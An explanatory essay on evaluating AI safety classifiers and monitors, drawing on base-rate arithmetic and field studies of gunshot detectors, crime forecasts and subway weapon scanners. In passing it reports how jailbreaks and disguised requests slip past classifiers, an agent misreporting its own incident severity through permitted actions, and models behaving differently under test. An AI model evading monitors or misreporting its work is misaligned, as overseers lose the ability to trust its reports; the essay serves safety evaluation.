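# Measuring whether deployed AI safety classifiers and monitors reduce harm

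## What do AI safety classifiers and monitors do, and what would count as reducing harm?

AI safety classifiers and monitors are programs that look for dangerous use of an AI model or dangerous conduct by one. A safety classifier scores a request, a response or a whole conversation for a type of harm, such as fraud or weapons-making, and can trigger a block if the score is high. A monitor reviews the activity of users or AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running code and operating other software), live or afterwards, and selects some of it for action. A positive decision by either system is called a flag. Developers run these systems because training a model to refuse harmful requests works only most of the time. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. *From Judgment to Interference*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues,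 describes a separate layer of moderation behind the model as general practice in commercial products.

Developers usually judge these safeguards by their scores on test sets and by the number of flags they raise, but neither measures harm. A fraud classifier, for example, is meant to reduce the number of people who lose money to fraud, and it is harder to tell whether it does this than whether it recognises fraud.

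### The kinds of safeguard

In the simplest arrangement, an input classifier reads the request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer, in some designs while the model is still writing it. Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released a family of models for both jobs and promoted it by citing its results on "major safety benchmarks", which are standard test sets. Live services use classifiers for more than blocking answers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several at once, each a version of its Claude model that detects one kind of violation. When a classifier detects a violation, the company may just add instructions that steer Claude's answer. It stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

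A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, instead of the text. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it, and a request disguised as a story or a cipher may still leave a recognisable trace inside the model. However, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined harmfulness scores based on internal activity and found that successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones.

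Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. For example, ten thousand political comments from the same account may be an influence operation, even if each comment is innocuous on its own. To detect such misuse, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then reviews an account's summaries together. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with normal usage and follow hacker forums for signs of abuse that the classifiers miss. Anthropic usually responds to misuse by an account with a warning or a ban, but a ban closes the account and may not stop the person behind it.

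Monitors that watch AI agents at work must also deal with damage that an agent does using permissions it rightly holds. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) compared a hard rule with a judge model as ways of keeping agents within their delegated tasks. The rule added no delay, while the system consulted the judge about 10 to 30 times per episode, at a median of 0.82 seconds each time. Neither prevented an agent from misreporting the severity of its own incident, since filing the report was authorised. A monitor of this type could show a violation rate of 0% while agents continued to do harm through permitted actions.

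### From a score to less harm

For any of these systems to reduce harm, five things have to happen in a row.

1. Coverage: the safeguard actually runs on the relevant traffic.
2. Detection: it flags the right cases.
3. Action: someone or something acts on the flag, with a block, a ban or an investigation.
4. Response: the person behind the request gives up, or at least loses time, and does not simply reword it or take it elsewhere. Harm that moves to another place, time, method or provider is displacement.
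5. Harm: fewer people suffer the fraud, attack or injury than otherwise would have.

Coverage is not guaranteed. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in AI applications, notes that a model's documentation records what its makers intended, and that later changes to prompts or training can make the deployed system differ from that description. Users' response is the link that researchers test least. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reviewed work on protecting young people, who often try to get around those protections, and found no paper that had tested a safeguard after users had a chance to adapt.

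Suppose a developer's monitor looks for people who use its model to write phishing messages, emails that trick the reader into giving up a password. A thousand fraudsters use the service each month. The monitor is very accurate, flagging 990 of them and only five honest users. Reviewers take two weeks to reach the flags, and then ban the 990 accounts. By then the fraudsters have sent their messages, and they open new accounts the same afternoon. The developer can truthfully report 990 correct bans a month, even though as many people lose their passwords as before.

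Few real safeguards will do this badly, but the losses at each step multiply even in milder cases. Another invented safeguard runs on 80% of the relevant traffic, flags 90% of the harmful cases there and acts in time on 90% of those flags. If half of the people it stops give up, it ends 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 32%, of the harmful attempts. Raising detection from 90% to 99%, which would show up on any good test set, lifts the total to 36%. No test set would show a rise in the share of people who give up, but raising that share from a half to three quarters lifts the total from 32% to 49%.

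Flags, bans and response times are process measures, which describe what the safeguard does. An outcome measure describes the harm itself, which in the phishing case is stolen passwords or the money lost through them. Process measures can improve even when harm does not fall. If each banned fraudster opened two new accounts, for example, the number of bans would double and the developer's figures would look better. Documentation has the same weakness. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, in a table of what different records can prove, that a record that someone implemented a mitigation does not establish that the mitigation works.

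An outcome measure is also not enough by itself. If phishing losses fall by a fifth after the monitor's launch, the cause may be that banks tightened their own checks in the same month. Researchers need to compare the outcome with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the safeguard. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group or period. For some harms, such as attacks with the mass-casualty weapons that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against, the number of incidents in any year is likely to be zero with or without the safeguard.

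### What a test set measures

Most of the published numbers concern detection, and most of those come from offline evaluation. Researchers collect cases, label each one harmful or harmless, run the safeguard over them away from any real user, and compare its flags with the labels. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, did this for 14 freely available classifiers on 79,331 prompts. Of every 100 prompts, Qwen's classifier sorted them as follows (the cells add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding):

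| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 46.0 | 8.8 |
| Truly harmless | 20.9 | 24.4 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful before any filtering, here about 55%. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 46.0 out of 54.8, or 84%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 46.0 out of 66.9, or 69%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier wrongly flags, here 20.9 out of 45.3, or 46%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Both involve the same 20.9 mistakes, which make up 31% of the flags and 46% of the harmless prompts. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which is far below 55% in the traffic of a general-purpose chatbot.

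All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score at which a classifier flags content. Qwen's classifier labels content safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. If it counts as safe instead, the same classifier's recall drops from 84% to 47%, taking it from first place to tenth on that measure, while its precision rises from 69% to 89%.

The labels have a threshold too. About 85% of the prompts came from a collection that another automated system had scored for toxicity, and the researchers called a prompt harmful if its score exceeded 0.5. With the cut-off at 0.7, the share of harmful prompts shrinks to 24.5% and the precision of Qwen's classifier to 34%. To a large extent, then, the test measured how far one classifier agrees with another. (The paper's two-by-two figures for the other 13 classifiers do not reproduce the precision it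 lists for them, so comparisons of precision between models need some caution.)

The other common kind of test attacks the system and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier studies attacked the model alone and ignored the filters that surround it in deployment. A test that includes the filters can also compare attack success with and without them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks on an undefended model succeeded 74% of the time. A safety classifier cut that to 3%, and five of six other safeguards made no clear difference. This is good evidence about detection, at least against those attacks, but the figures depended on how ungraded responses were counted. The grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and counting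 those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per safeguard.

Researchers often measure harmful answers without clearly defining them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that scored the answers. Fourteen used a scorer that only checks for phrases of refusal.

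*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared how much a benchmark's prompts and its scorer affect the unsafe rate it reports. The study paired every set of prompts from five well-known benchmarks with every scorer, using 13 open-source models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer rated 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of them unsafe. Across all the benchmarks, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

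The scores still carry some information despite the disagreement. The safest and least safe models kept their places under almost any scoring, while one model in the middle moved across nine ranks. Benchmarks also ranked models similarly on fraud but very differently on privacy. Each scorer combines a judge model, a set of instructions and a threshold, so the study cannot show which of these causes the disagreement. The figures from Harsh and colleagues suggest that the threshold alone can have a large effect.

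A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four models on disguised requests. Their scores were within 0.08 of one another on the harmful requests, but spread over two thirds of the possible range on harmless requests disguised the same way.

### Why good scores do not settle the matter

In any such test, one successful attack proves that harm remains, but good scores do not prove that a system is safer. Calling a system safe is a claim about every attack that anyone might try, and a test set contains only the attacks its builders thought of.

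A successful attack in a laboratory proves that a safeguard can fail, but not that anyone has come to harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that its own scores compare answers with a written criterion and do not measure whether an answer would help anyone do damage. Test sets are still useful because they quickly show how many harmful requests a classifier misses, and one that misses three quarters of them cannot prevent much harm. Good detection is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a safeguard that works by flagging to reduce harm.

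Offline evaluation measures only detection, because the later steps toward harm depend on people. A test prompt has no user who might open a second account and no victim who might lose money. Simulation can measure a little more, though not real-world harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in a physical environment, reports how often a malicious instruction passes the safeguard without any intervention and, separately, how often the simulated hazard then occurs. The second figure is typically lower, because an agent that accepts a bad instruction may still fail to carry it out.

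Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working as agents handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, which suggests that offline scores can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

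*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) ranks types of evidence from hand-picked demonstrations up to studies of working deployments. Only deployment studies support claims about risk in actual use, but their typical weaknesses are selection bias, other changes in the organisation at the same time, and events too rare to count with confidence.

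### The comparison with policing

Police forces have faced this problem for longer. They bought gunshot detectors, crime forecasts and weapon scanners on the basis of vendors' accuracy claims and counts of alerts (the policing word for flags), and researchers later did field studies of what the tools achieved. As with AI safeguards, the events are rare, offenders adapt, every alert takes up somebody's time, and the seller often supplies the numbers. AI developers have some advantages over police. A developer can block a request at once, while an officer has to drive to the scene, and it can see all the traffic on its own service, while a gunshot detector covers only the streets around it. But the developer rarely sees the harm. A shooting usually leaves a victim and a hospital record, whether or not a detector picked it up. A phishing message does its harm after it leaves the service, and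 the person who loses money to it will probably never learn that a model wrote it, let alone which one.

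## What did controlled studies of policing technology find?

Researchers have measured what gunshot detectors and crime forecasts did and what happened to crime afterwards. Police with gunshot detectors learned of gunfire sooner and usually found the scene faster, but the largest evaluation found no fall in shootings. Trials of crime forecasts have had conflicting results, partly because they tested different things.

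ShotSpotter, the leading gunshot detector, uses about 20 microphones per square mile to locate gunfire. Company staff check each recording and pass confirmed gunshots to police dispatchers, which the company says takes less than a minute on average. According to Policing Insight, more than 170 American cities and towns have adopted the system, which costs $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile per year. The microphones are small and hard to spot, so their presence alone is unlikely to deter anyone. If the system prevents shootings, it has to be because officers arrive quickly at the right place and people come to expect that firing a gun will get them caught.

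### How the researchers built a comparison area

*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City and Chicago* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) used fifteen years of police records from Chicago (2005 to 2019) and thirteen from Kansas City. Kansas City installed ShotSpotter over 3.5 square miles in September 2012 and never changed the area. Chicago began the same month with a pilot of about three square miles, then expanded in stages between February 2017 and May 2018 until the system covered 137 square miles, or 60% of the city.

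Neither city chose the covered streets at random. Kansas City's covered area made up about 1% of the city but had 16% of its fatal shootings, so comparing it with the rest of the city would be misleading. Piza's team instead used synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison area from many real places. Their version is called microsynthetic because each place is only a street segment, meaning both sides of a street between two intersections. The closest study to a randomised trial of gunshot sensors, by Ratcliffe and colleagues at 34 camera sites in Philadelphia, mainly measured police workload.

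1. The researchers gathered the history of all 33,848 segments in the city before the sensors arrived. They used 18 characteristics, including shootings, gun robberies, arrests, poverty, population and the presence of police cameras.
2. Software gave each uncovered segment a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted totals matched the totals for the 1,597 covered segments. A segment that resembles the covered area counts for a lot, and one that does not may count for almost nothing.
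3. The researchers then followed both groups after September 2012, keeping the weights fixed. The estimated effect is the covered total minus the weighted total of the uncovered segments.
4. To see how large a difference could arise by luck, they repeated the calculation 250 times on made-up assignments, pretending that other streets had received the sensors.

In an invented example, sensors are installed in an area of six streets that had 20 shootings beforehand. No single uncovered street resembles the whole area, but two can be combined to match it. Ash Street had 2 shootings and Birch Street had 6, so giving Ash a weight of 4 and Birch a weight of 2 produces a comparison area of six streets with 4 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 20 shootings. Violence then rises across the city, with 3 shootings on Ash and 7 on Birch, so the comparison area now has 4 × 3 + 2 × 7 = 26. If shootings in the covered area rise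 only to 23, the estimated effect of the sensors is three fewer shootings.

The comparison area is a good guide to what would have happened without the technology only if nothing else changed on the covered streets alone. That assumption is harder to defend in Chicago, which by the end of 2019 had also opened intelligence centres in 13 police districts, where analysts watched camera feeds and sensor alerts and briefed officers. Piza's team adjusted for these centres when they studied evidence and solved cases, but did not match on them when they studied crime.

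Piza and colleagues call the Kansas City match perfect, and 17 of the 18 rows in their table agree almost to the decimal. But the remaining row lists 1,091 earlier gun assaults and robberies in the covered area and 460 in the comparison area. This is probably a misprint. If it is not, those crimes fell sharply relative to the comparison area, despite the finding of "no change."

### Faster police, but no fall in shootings

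ShotSpotter alerts in Kansas City came a median of 93 seconds before the first emergency call, Piza reports in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. The researchers used GPS traces of patrol cars to measure how long officers spent looking for the scene, counting from when a car came within 500 metres of the reported location until it parked. For gunfire with no known victim, officers in Kansas City took 267 seconds after an alert and 391 after a call. In Chicago they took 139 seconds after an alert and 149 after a call. Officers in both cities also parked closer to the reported location after an alert and were more likely to stop. The Kansas City times for shootings with victims are weak evidence because they come from only 15 non-fatal and nine fatal alerts.

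These gains may not carry over to the police response as a whole, because a shorter search at the scene does not make up for officers arriving later. Vital City also cites a study by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, who found that after Chicago adopted ShotSpotter, police took about a minute longer to dispatch officers and nearly two minutes longer to arrive.

Two analyses cover crime in Chicago. The later one, *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024), compares whole police districts instead of streets. It uses a staggered difference-in-differences design. The researchers measured the change in each district after it received sensors, then subtracted the change over the same months in districts that did not have them yet, weighted to resemble that district. The table shows these results beside those for Kansas City. An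 asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap so large.

| Difference from the comparison area | Kansas City (streets) | Chicago (districts) |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | +30%* | no data |
| Guns recovered | +11% | +11%* |
| Emergency calls about shots fired | −22%* | +3% |
| Fatal shootings | −1% | +1% |
| Non-fatal shootings | −1% | +3% |
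| Other gun assaults and robberies | −1% | +1% |

The process measures in the first two rows improved, though the increase in guns recovered in Kansas City is borderline. The bottom three rows count people shot, robbed or threatened with a gun, and these counts barely changed. Piza told Northeastern Global News that "none of those procedural benefits translated to any public safety gains".

The Kansas City study found little change in shootings, but this does not prove that the sensors had no effect. After the sensors arrived, the covered area had 389 non-fatal shootings and the comparison area had 395. With counts this small, the data are consistent with anything from 24% fewer non-fatal shootings to 15% more. For fatal shootings, the range is from 26% fewer to 31% more. A dramatic benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a 10% reduction.

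The earlier, street-level analysis of Chicago found more gun crime on the streets that ShotSpotter covered. Piza's team ran a separate comparison for each of ten stages of the rollout and then averaged them. In the average stage, the covered streets had about 16 more fatal shootings than the comparison streets, 78 more non-fatal shootings and 114 more gun assaults and robberies, all statistically significant. The sensors are unlikely to have caused these increases, especially in robberies where nobody fired, which they cannot detect. A rise in crimes that the tool cannot affect usually means that crime trends in the two areas differed for some other reason. The increase also disappeared when the researchers compared districts instead of streets. Neither analysis found that ShotSpotter reduced shootings across the city, and that shared finding deserves more weight than the size of either estimate.

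In February 2024 Chicago's mayor announced that the city would drop the system, which cost $8.8 million to $12.3 million a year. Piza had shown city officials his results a couple of weeks earlier, but the mayor had already promised during his campaign to drop the system.

### Why did shots-fired calls fall in only one city?

The only outcome that improved in Kansas City was the number of shots-fired calls, which fell 22%. Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2024), in *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri*, consider this drop a possible benefit and suggest that police forces whose priority is to reduce illegal gunfire may want to consider the technology. Earlier research in St. Louis similarly found about 30% fewer calls and no change in violent crime.

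People may really have fired fewer shots into the air, while the shootings meant to hurt someone continued. But calls could also fall because residents who see patrol cars turn up without a call stop reporting gunfire. Only a few would need to stop. A study of Washington and Oakland that Piza and colleagues cite found that only 12% of the gunfire detected by sensors led to an emergency call. If 100 gunshots led to 9.3 calls instead of 12, calls would fall by 22% with no change in gunfire.

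Two facts count against this second explanation. Kansas City's police keep the boundaries of the covered area secret, so residents could only have guessed that sensors were doing the reporting. And if sensors generally make people stop calling, calls should also have dropped in Chicago, but the district analysis found no clear change there, and the street-level analysis found 45% more calls in the pilot area than in the comparison area. Another team found that calls about gun crime went up in Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, Virginia.

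Sensor counts cannot settle the question, because no sensors recorded gunfire before installation or in the comparison area. The number of shots-fired calls probably depends on both how much gunfire there is and how readily people report it, which seems to vary from city to city. AI developers who count user complaints have the same problem, since complaints can fall because there is less abuse or because users have stopped reporting it.

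### Does a faster response help in other ways?

Defenders of gunshot detection reply that it shouldn't be judged by deterrence. The system reacts after a shot is fired, so its value may lie in saving the victim or catching the shooter. Connealy and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be a tool for reducing crime. Kansas City bought it partly for prevention, but saving lives and solving crimes would be worthwhile even if it didn't deter shootings, and researchers have measured both outcomes.

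The main evidence on survival comes from Camden, New Jersey, where Anna Goldenberg and colleagues studied 627 shootings. Police and ambulances arrived sooner when a gunshot sensor reported the shooting. Police drove the victim to hospital in 36% of those cases, compared with 4% of cases reported by emergency call. These shorter delays were expected to reduce deaths, but death rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. A study of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the groups may have differed in how severe their injuries were.

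The claim that the technology improves evidence collection is better supported. The 30% rise in Kansas City's ballistic evidence was in entries to a national database that links cartridge cases from different crimes to the same gun. However, Piza and colleagues found no significant increase in such evidence for individual shootings with a victim, so most of the extra material probably came from places where nobody was hit. In Chicago, the odds that police recovered a gun from a fatal shooting were 45% higher in covered areas, but the odds were not higher for non-fatal shootings.

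For these comparisons the team used entropy balancing, which works on single incidents much as synthetic control works on streets. It weights the shootings outside the covered area so that, on average, they match those inside it on factors such as time of year, neighbourhood and weather. The team then compared the odds that police had cleared the case, which normally means that they had arrested someone. These odds did not differ significantly in either city, for fatal or non-fatal shootings. Chicago had more than 9,000 non-fatal shootings in covered areas, so the plausible range for these is fairly narrow, from 3% lower odds to 22% higher. Kansas City had only 109 fatal shootings in the covered area, and the range for these is much wider, from 13% lower odds to more than double.

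A cartridge case can also help solve a different crime months later in another part of the city, and a comparison of individual shootings would miss that. None of these studies measured how often this happens. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025) concludes that police departments should hire enough staff to answer calls and investigate crimes before asking whether the extra information is worth its price.

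### Why a useless tool can look effective

Some evaluations report large effects on crime. Connealy and colleagues cite a study in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that found about 24% less violent gun crime, and another in Cincinnati that found 46% fewer gun assaults in covered neighbourhoods than in comparison ones. A cost-benefit analysis for Winston-Salem estimated a return of $15 to $25 for every dollar spent, but this estimate depends on the crime reduction being real. Connealy and colleagues note that both cities covered much smaller areas than Chicago, and suggest that the technology may work better when police concentrate it on a few violent places.

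That is possible, but results from small, violent places are also the most distorted by regression to the mean. An unusually bad year is partly due to bad luck, which doesn't usually repeat, so the next year tends to be closer to normal.

Suppose a city has ten districts, each averaging 20 shootings a year. By chance, the count in any one district will be between 13 and 27 in about nine years out of ten, and the worst district in a typical year will have about 27. If the city puts a new device in that district and the device has no effect, the best guess for the following year is 20 shootings, because 20 is still the district's average. The mayor could then accurately report a 26% drop in shootings, even though the device didn't cause it.

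A comparison group solves this only if the comparison district had an equally bad year for the same reason. If the evaluator picks an ordinary district that had 20 shootings in both years, the useless device still appears to have cut shootings by 26%. Cities tend to put gunshot sensors in the areas with the most gun violence, as the Manhattan Institute found. Whether this distorts an evaluation depends on how the city chose those areas. A neighbourhood that has been violent for ten years will probably stay violent, with or without sensors, while one chosen after a single terrible summer will probably improve.

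The same effect can also make a tool look harmful. For example, an evaluator might match a covered street that always has about six shootings a year with a calmer street that averages two but happened to have six in the year before installation. If the calmer street returns to two the next year and the covered street stays at six, the tool appears to have caused four extra shootings. A similar mismatch may have contributed to the odd street-level result in Chicago. By the end of the rollout, the covered area contained 80% of the city's fatal shootings, so the software may have had to build its comparison from calmer streets that had just had an unusually violent period.

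Matching on a longer history reduces both errors, because luck averages out over time. Piza's team had more than five years of earlier data for Kansas City, but only 2 to 3.25 years for most stages in Chicago. An AI developer that adds a classifier in response to a surge of abuse is in the same position as the mayor with the new device, and a chart of abuse before and after the launch will make the classifier look more effective than it is.

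### Three trials of crime forecasts

Crime-forecasting software estimates where crimes are likely to happen next, so that police can patrol there first. Unlike microphones, forecasts are easy to randomise, because a police force can give them to some officers and not others. Trials in three American cities did this in different ways.

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, matched six districts into pairs with similar crime and randomly assigned one district in each pair to use forecasts. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, published an evaluation in 2014. The police department built a statistical model that divided the city into squares 400 feet wide. Squares with at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month appeared in orange on the officers' maps, and those above 60% in red. The other three districts used maps of where crimes had recently clustered. Both groups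 had money for overtime patrols, so the trial tested what forecasts add to patrols already guided by crime maps.

The department reported that more than half of later property crimes occurred in the squares its model marked, which would be respectable recall on a test set. But crime did not fall significantly more in the forecast districts than in the others. RAND estimated that the forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less on the operations, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have spent similar amounts.

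George Mohler, who co-wrote the ShotSpotter evaluation, led a trial in Los Angeles, published in 2015. His team's algorithm, adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, temporarily raises the estimated risk near each crime. Each day, in three police divisions, the researchers randomly assigned officers a map from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst. Across this trial and a parallel one in Kent, England, the algorithm's areas captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' areas. In Los Angeles, patrols guided by the algorithm were associated with an average 7.4% reduction in crime, while patrols guided by the analysts had no significant effect. The researchers estimated the 7.4% by relating crime to the time officers spent in the marked areas. Because that time was not randomly assigned, the estimate is less reliable than a direct comparison of algorithm days with analyst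 days.

In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues took crime forecasts as given and varied how police responded to them. They randomly assigned 20 districts to four conditions. In the first, officers only heard about the forecast areas at the start of a shift. In the second, a marked car patrolled those areas and did nothing else. In the third, an unmarked car did the same, and in the fourth, police carried on as usual. With marked cars, property crime in the forecast areas was 31% lower than expected, but the result was not statistically significant. Neither telling officers about the areas nor using unmarked cars reduced property crime meaningfully, and the results for violent crime were erratic.

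### Why the trials disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison differed each time:

| Trial | What police did with the forecast | Compared with | Effect on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Overtime patrols | Overtime patrols guided by recent crime | No significant difference |
| Los Angeles | Patrols on randomly chosen days | Patrols guided by a crime analyst | 7.4% lower on average |
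| Philadelphia | Briefing, marked car or unmarked car | Normal policing | 31% lower property crime with marked cars, not significant |

The Philadelphia trial had no group that sent the same marked cars to places chosen some other way, so the cars might have done just as well in areas that an officer had picked from memory. Only the trials in Shreveport and Los Angeles could show whether the forecast itself was useful, and they compared it with different alternatives. Shreveport's alternative, a map of past crimes, may have been hard to improve on. The squares that the forecast marked changed so little that analysts reran the model only once a month, which suggests that it mostly picked out places that were always risky. A map of past crimes would show many of the same places. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport trial, says future studies should check how much the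 two kinds of map differ in the streets they send officers to.

Police also varied in how thoroughly they acted on the forecasts. In Shreveport, commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on a common strategy, but the meetings never took place. Two of the forecast districts, which shared a commander, each used about 2,000 officer hours. Their patrols stopped people for minor violations and asked residents about recent burglaries. The third district used about 1,200 hours and concentrated on drugs and truancy, with officers who also had to answer ordinary calls. Monthly hours in the forecast districts fell by more than 60% over the seven months.

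Property crime in the first two districts was 35% lower than in their comparison districts during the first four months, when effort was high, but the difference disappeared once effort declined. This is weak evidence that forecasts work if police use them properly, because RAND's researchers found the pattern by dividing the data after the trial, and with so few districts and months, some division was likely to show a large drop by chance. Even if the drop was real, the extra patrols could have caused it, rather than the forecasts. In Philadelphia, telling officers about the forecast areas had no measurable effect, which suggests that information alone does little.

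Small crime counts also limited all three trials. A forecast is most useful to a patrol when it marks a small area for a short time, but few crimes happen within those limits, even in risky areas. If a group of squares would normally have four burglaries in three months, chance alone will reduce that to two or fewer almost a quarter of the time. The count alone would not show whether this had happened or a patrol had halved the burglary rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 20%, a trial needs roughly 350 crimes in the comparison group and as many expected in the treatment group if the treatment had no effect. Crimes also tend to come in bursts, which raises the number needed. The Shreveport evaluation lists low statistical power among its possible explanations for finding no effect, and Ratcliffe's team said that their small squares made statistical significance hard to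 reach.

In the most favourable trial, Mohler and a co-author, Jeffrey Brantingham, had a financial stake because they had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm. In Shreveport, by contrast, the police built the model and outsiders evaluated it. A financial stake does not make a result wrong, and random assignment gives researchers much less room to favour their own product because they cannot pick the days on which it is used. But they still choose which outcome to report and how to model it, and the 7.4% figure depends on such a choice. Repeating the trial with researchers who have no financial stake would be more useful than further analysis of the same data. The same applies to AI developers' evaluations of their own safeguards.

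## How many flags are correct when the harm is rare?

The share of flags that are correct depends on both the classifier and how common harm is. If one conversation in ten thousand is harmful, there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Test sets hide this problem because their builders include many harmful cases. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, for example, more than half of the prompts were harmful.

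### The calculation

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its classifier has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. (The base rate is invented, but the other two figures come from Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards.)

The classifier flags 78 of the 100 harmful conversations and 9,999 (1%) of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 10,077 flags, 78 are correct, so the precision is about 0.8%. A reviewer would have to read about 129 flagged conversations to find each harmful one.

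If the developer cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05% without losing any recall, the wrong flags fall to about 500. Then 78 of 578 flags are right, a precision of about 13.5%. Improving recall raises precision much less. With the false-positive rate still at 1%, a classifier that caught all 100 harmful conversations would have a precision of about 1%. For half of the flags to be right at 78% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 12,800 harmless conversations.

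The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The table applies it to the same classifier, with a recall of 78%, in places where harm is more or less common.

| Base rate | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a typical test set) | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 44% | 94% |
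| 0.1% | 7% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 13.5% |

The two versions look almost equally good on the test set, but at a base rate of 0.01% one is about 17 times as precise as the other. The base rate has an even larger effect on a classifier with many false positives. Qwen's classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless prompts in that test, yet 69% of its flags were correct. If its error rates stayed the same in traffic with a base rate of 0.01%, about one flag in 5,500 would be correct. They probably wouldn't stay exactly the same, since many of the harmless prompts in a safety test resemble harmful ones and most everyday requests do not.

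A classifier with a precision of 0.8% can still be useful for choosing which conversations get a quick second check, because harm is 77 times as common among the flagged conversations as in the traffic as a whole. But if every flag triggers an automatic ban, more than 99 of every 100 bans fall on harmless users.

### A limit set by the flag rate

Outsiders often know only a classifier's flag rate, the share of all traffic that it flags. Anthropic, for example, has reported that one of its classifiers refuses 0.05% of live traffic. That number alone puts a ceiling on precision, because a classifier cannot raise more correct flags than there are harmful cases. If 0.01% of traffic is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones and produce 500 flags. Even if the classifier catches all 100, the other 400 flags are wrong, so at most a fifth of the flags can be right. With a recall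 of 78%, the share is 78 out of 500, or 15.6%. (This is a little higher than the 13.5% above because 0.05% is now the share of all conversations flagged, not the share of harmless ones.)

A low flag rate also limits recall. A classifier that flags 50 conversations when 100 are harmful must miss at least half of the harmful ones. A developer that wants both high precision and high recall therefore needs a flag rate close to the base rate of harm.

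Nobody knows the exact base rate on a live service, but reviewing a sample of flags gives a minimum. If flags make up 0.05% of traffic and reviewers confirm 15% of them, at least 0.0075% of traffic is harmful. The true figure also includes the harmful traffic that the classifier misses.

### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York City tested Evolv's portable weapon scanners at 20 subway stations. The police published the results in a four-sentence statement, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. In 30 days, the police carried out 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false positives. They found 12 knives and no guns, and would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024).

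The police gave the false-positive rate as 4.29%, which is 118 false alerts divided by all 2,749 scans. If each knife set off one alert, 118 of the 130 alerts were false, or 91%, though a passenger might take the police figure to mean that only about 4% were. The other 9% found a blade of some kind, so no alert was correct if the purpose was to find guns.

Guns were bound to be rare in the pilot. By 24 March that year, police had seized 450 weapons in the transit system, including 19 illegal guns, according to the City of New York (2024). That is about one gun every four or five days in a system that millions of people use. Seizures do not show how many riders carry a gun, but if one in 10,000 does, there would be about a 76% chance that none of the people scanned in 2,749 scans had one, and even a perfect scanner would then find nothing. At the pilot's pace of about 91 scans a day, police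 would need almost eleven months to have a 95% chance of scanning at least one armed rider. The scanners would raise roughly 430 false alerts for every armed rider scanned.

The pilot therefore provided evidence about false alerts but was almost useless for measuring recall. The scanners found no guns, which does not show that they miss guns. Riders could refuse a search, and the police did not report how many did. Anyone carrying a gun had a good reason to refuse, so guns may have been rarer among the people scanned than among riders in general.

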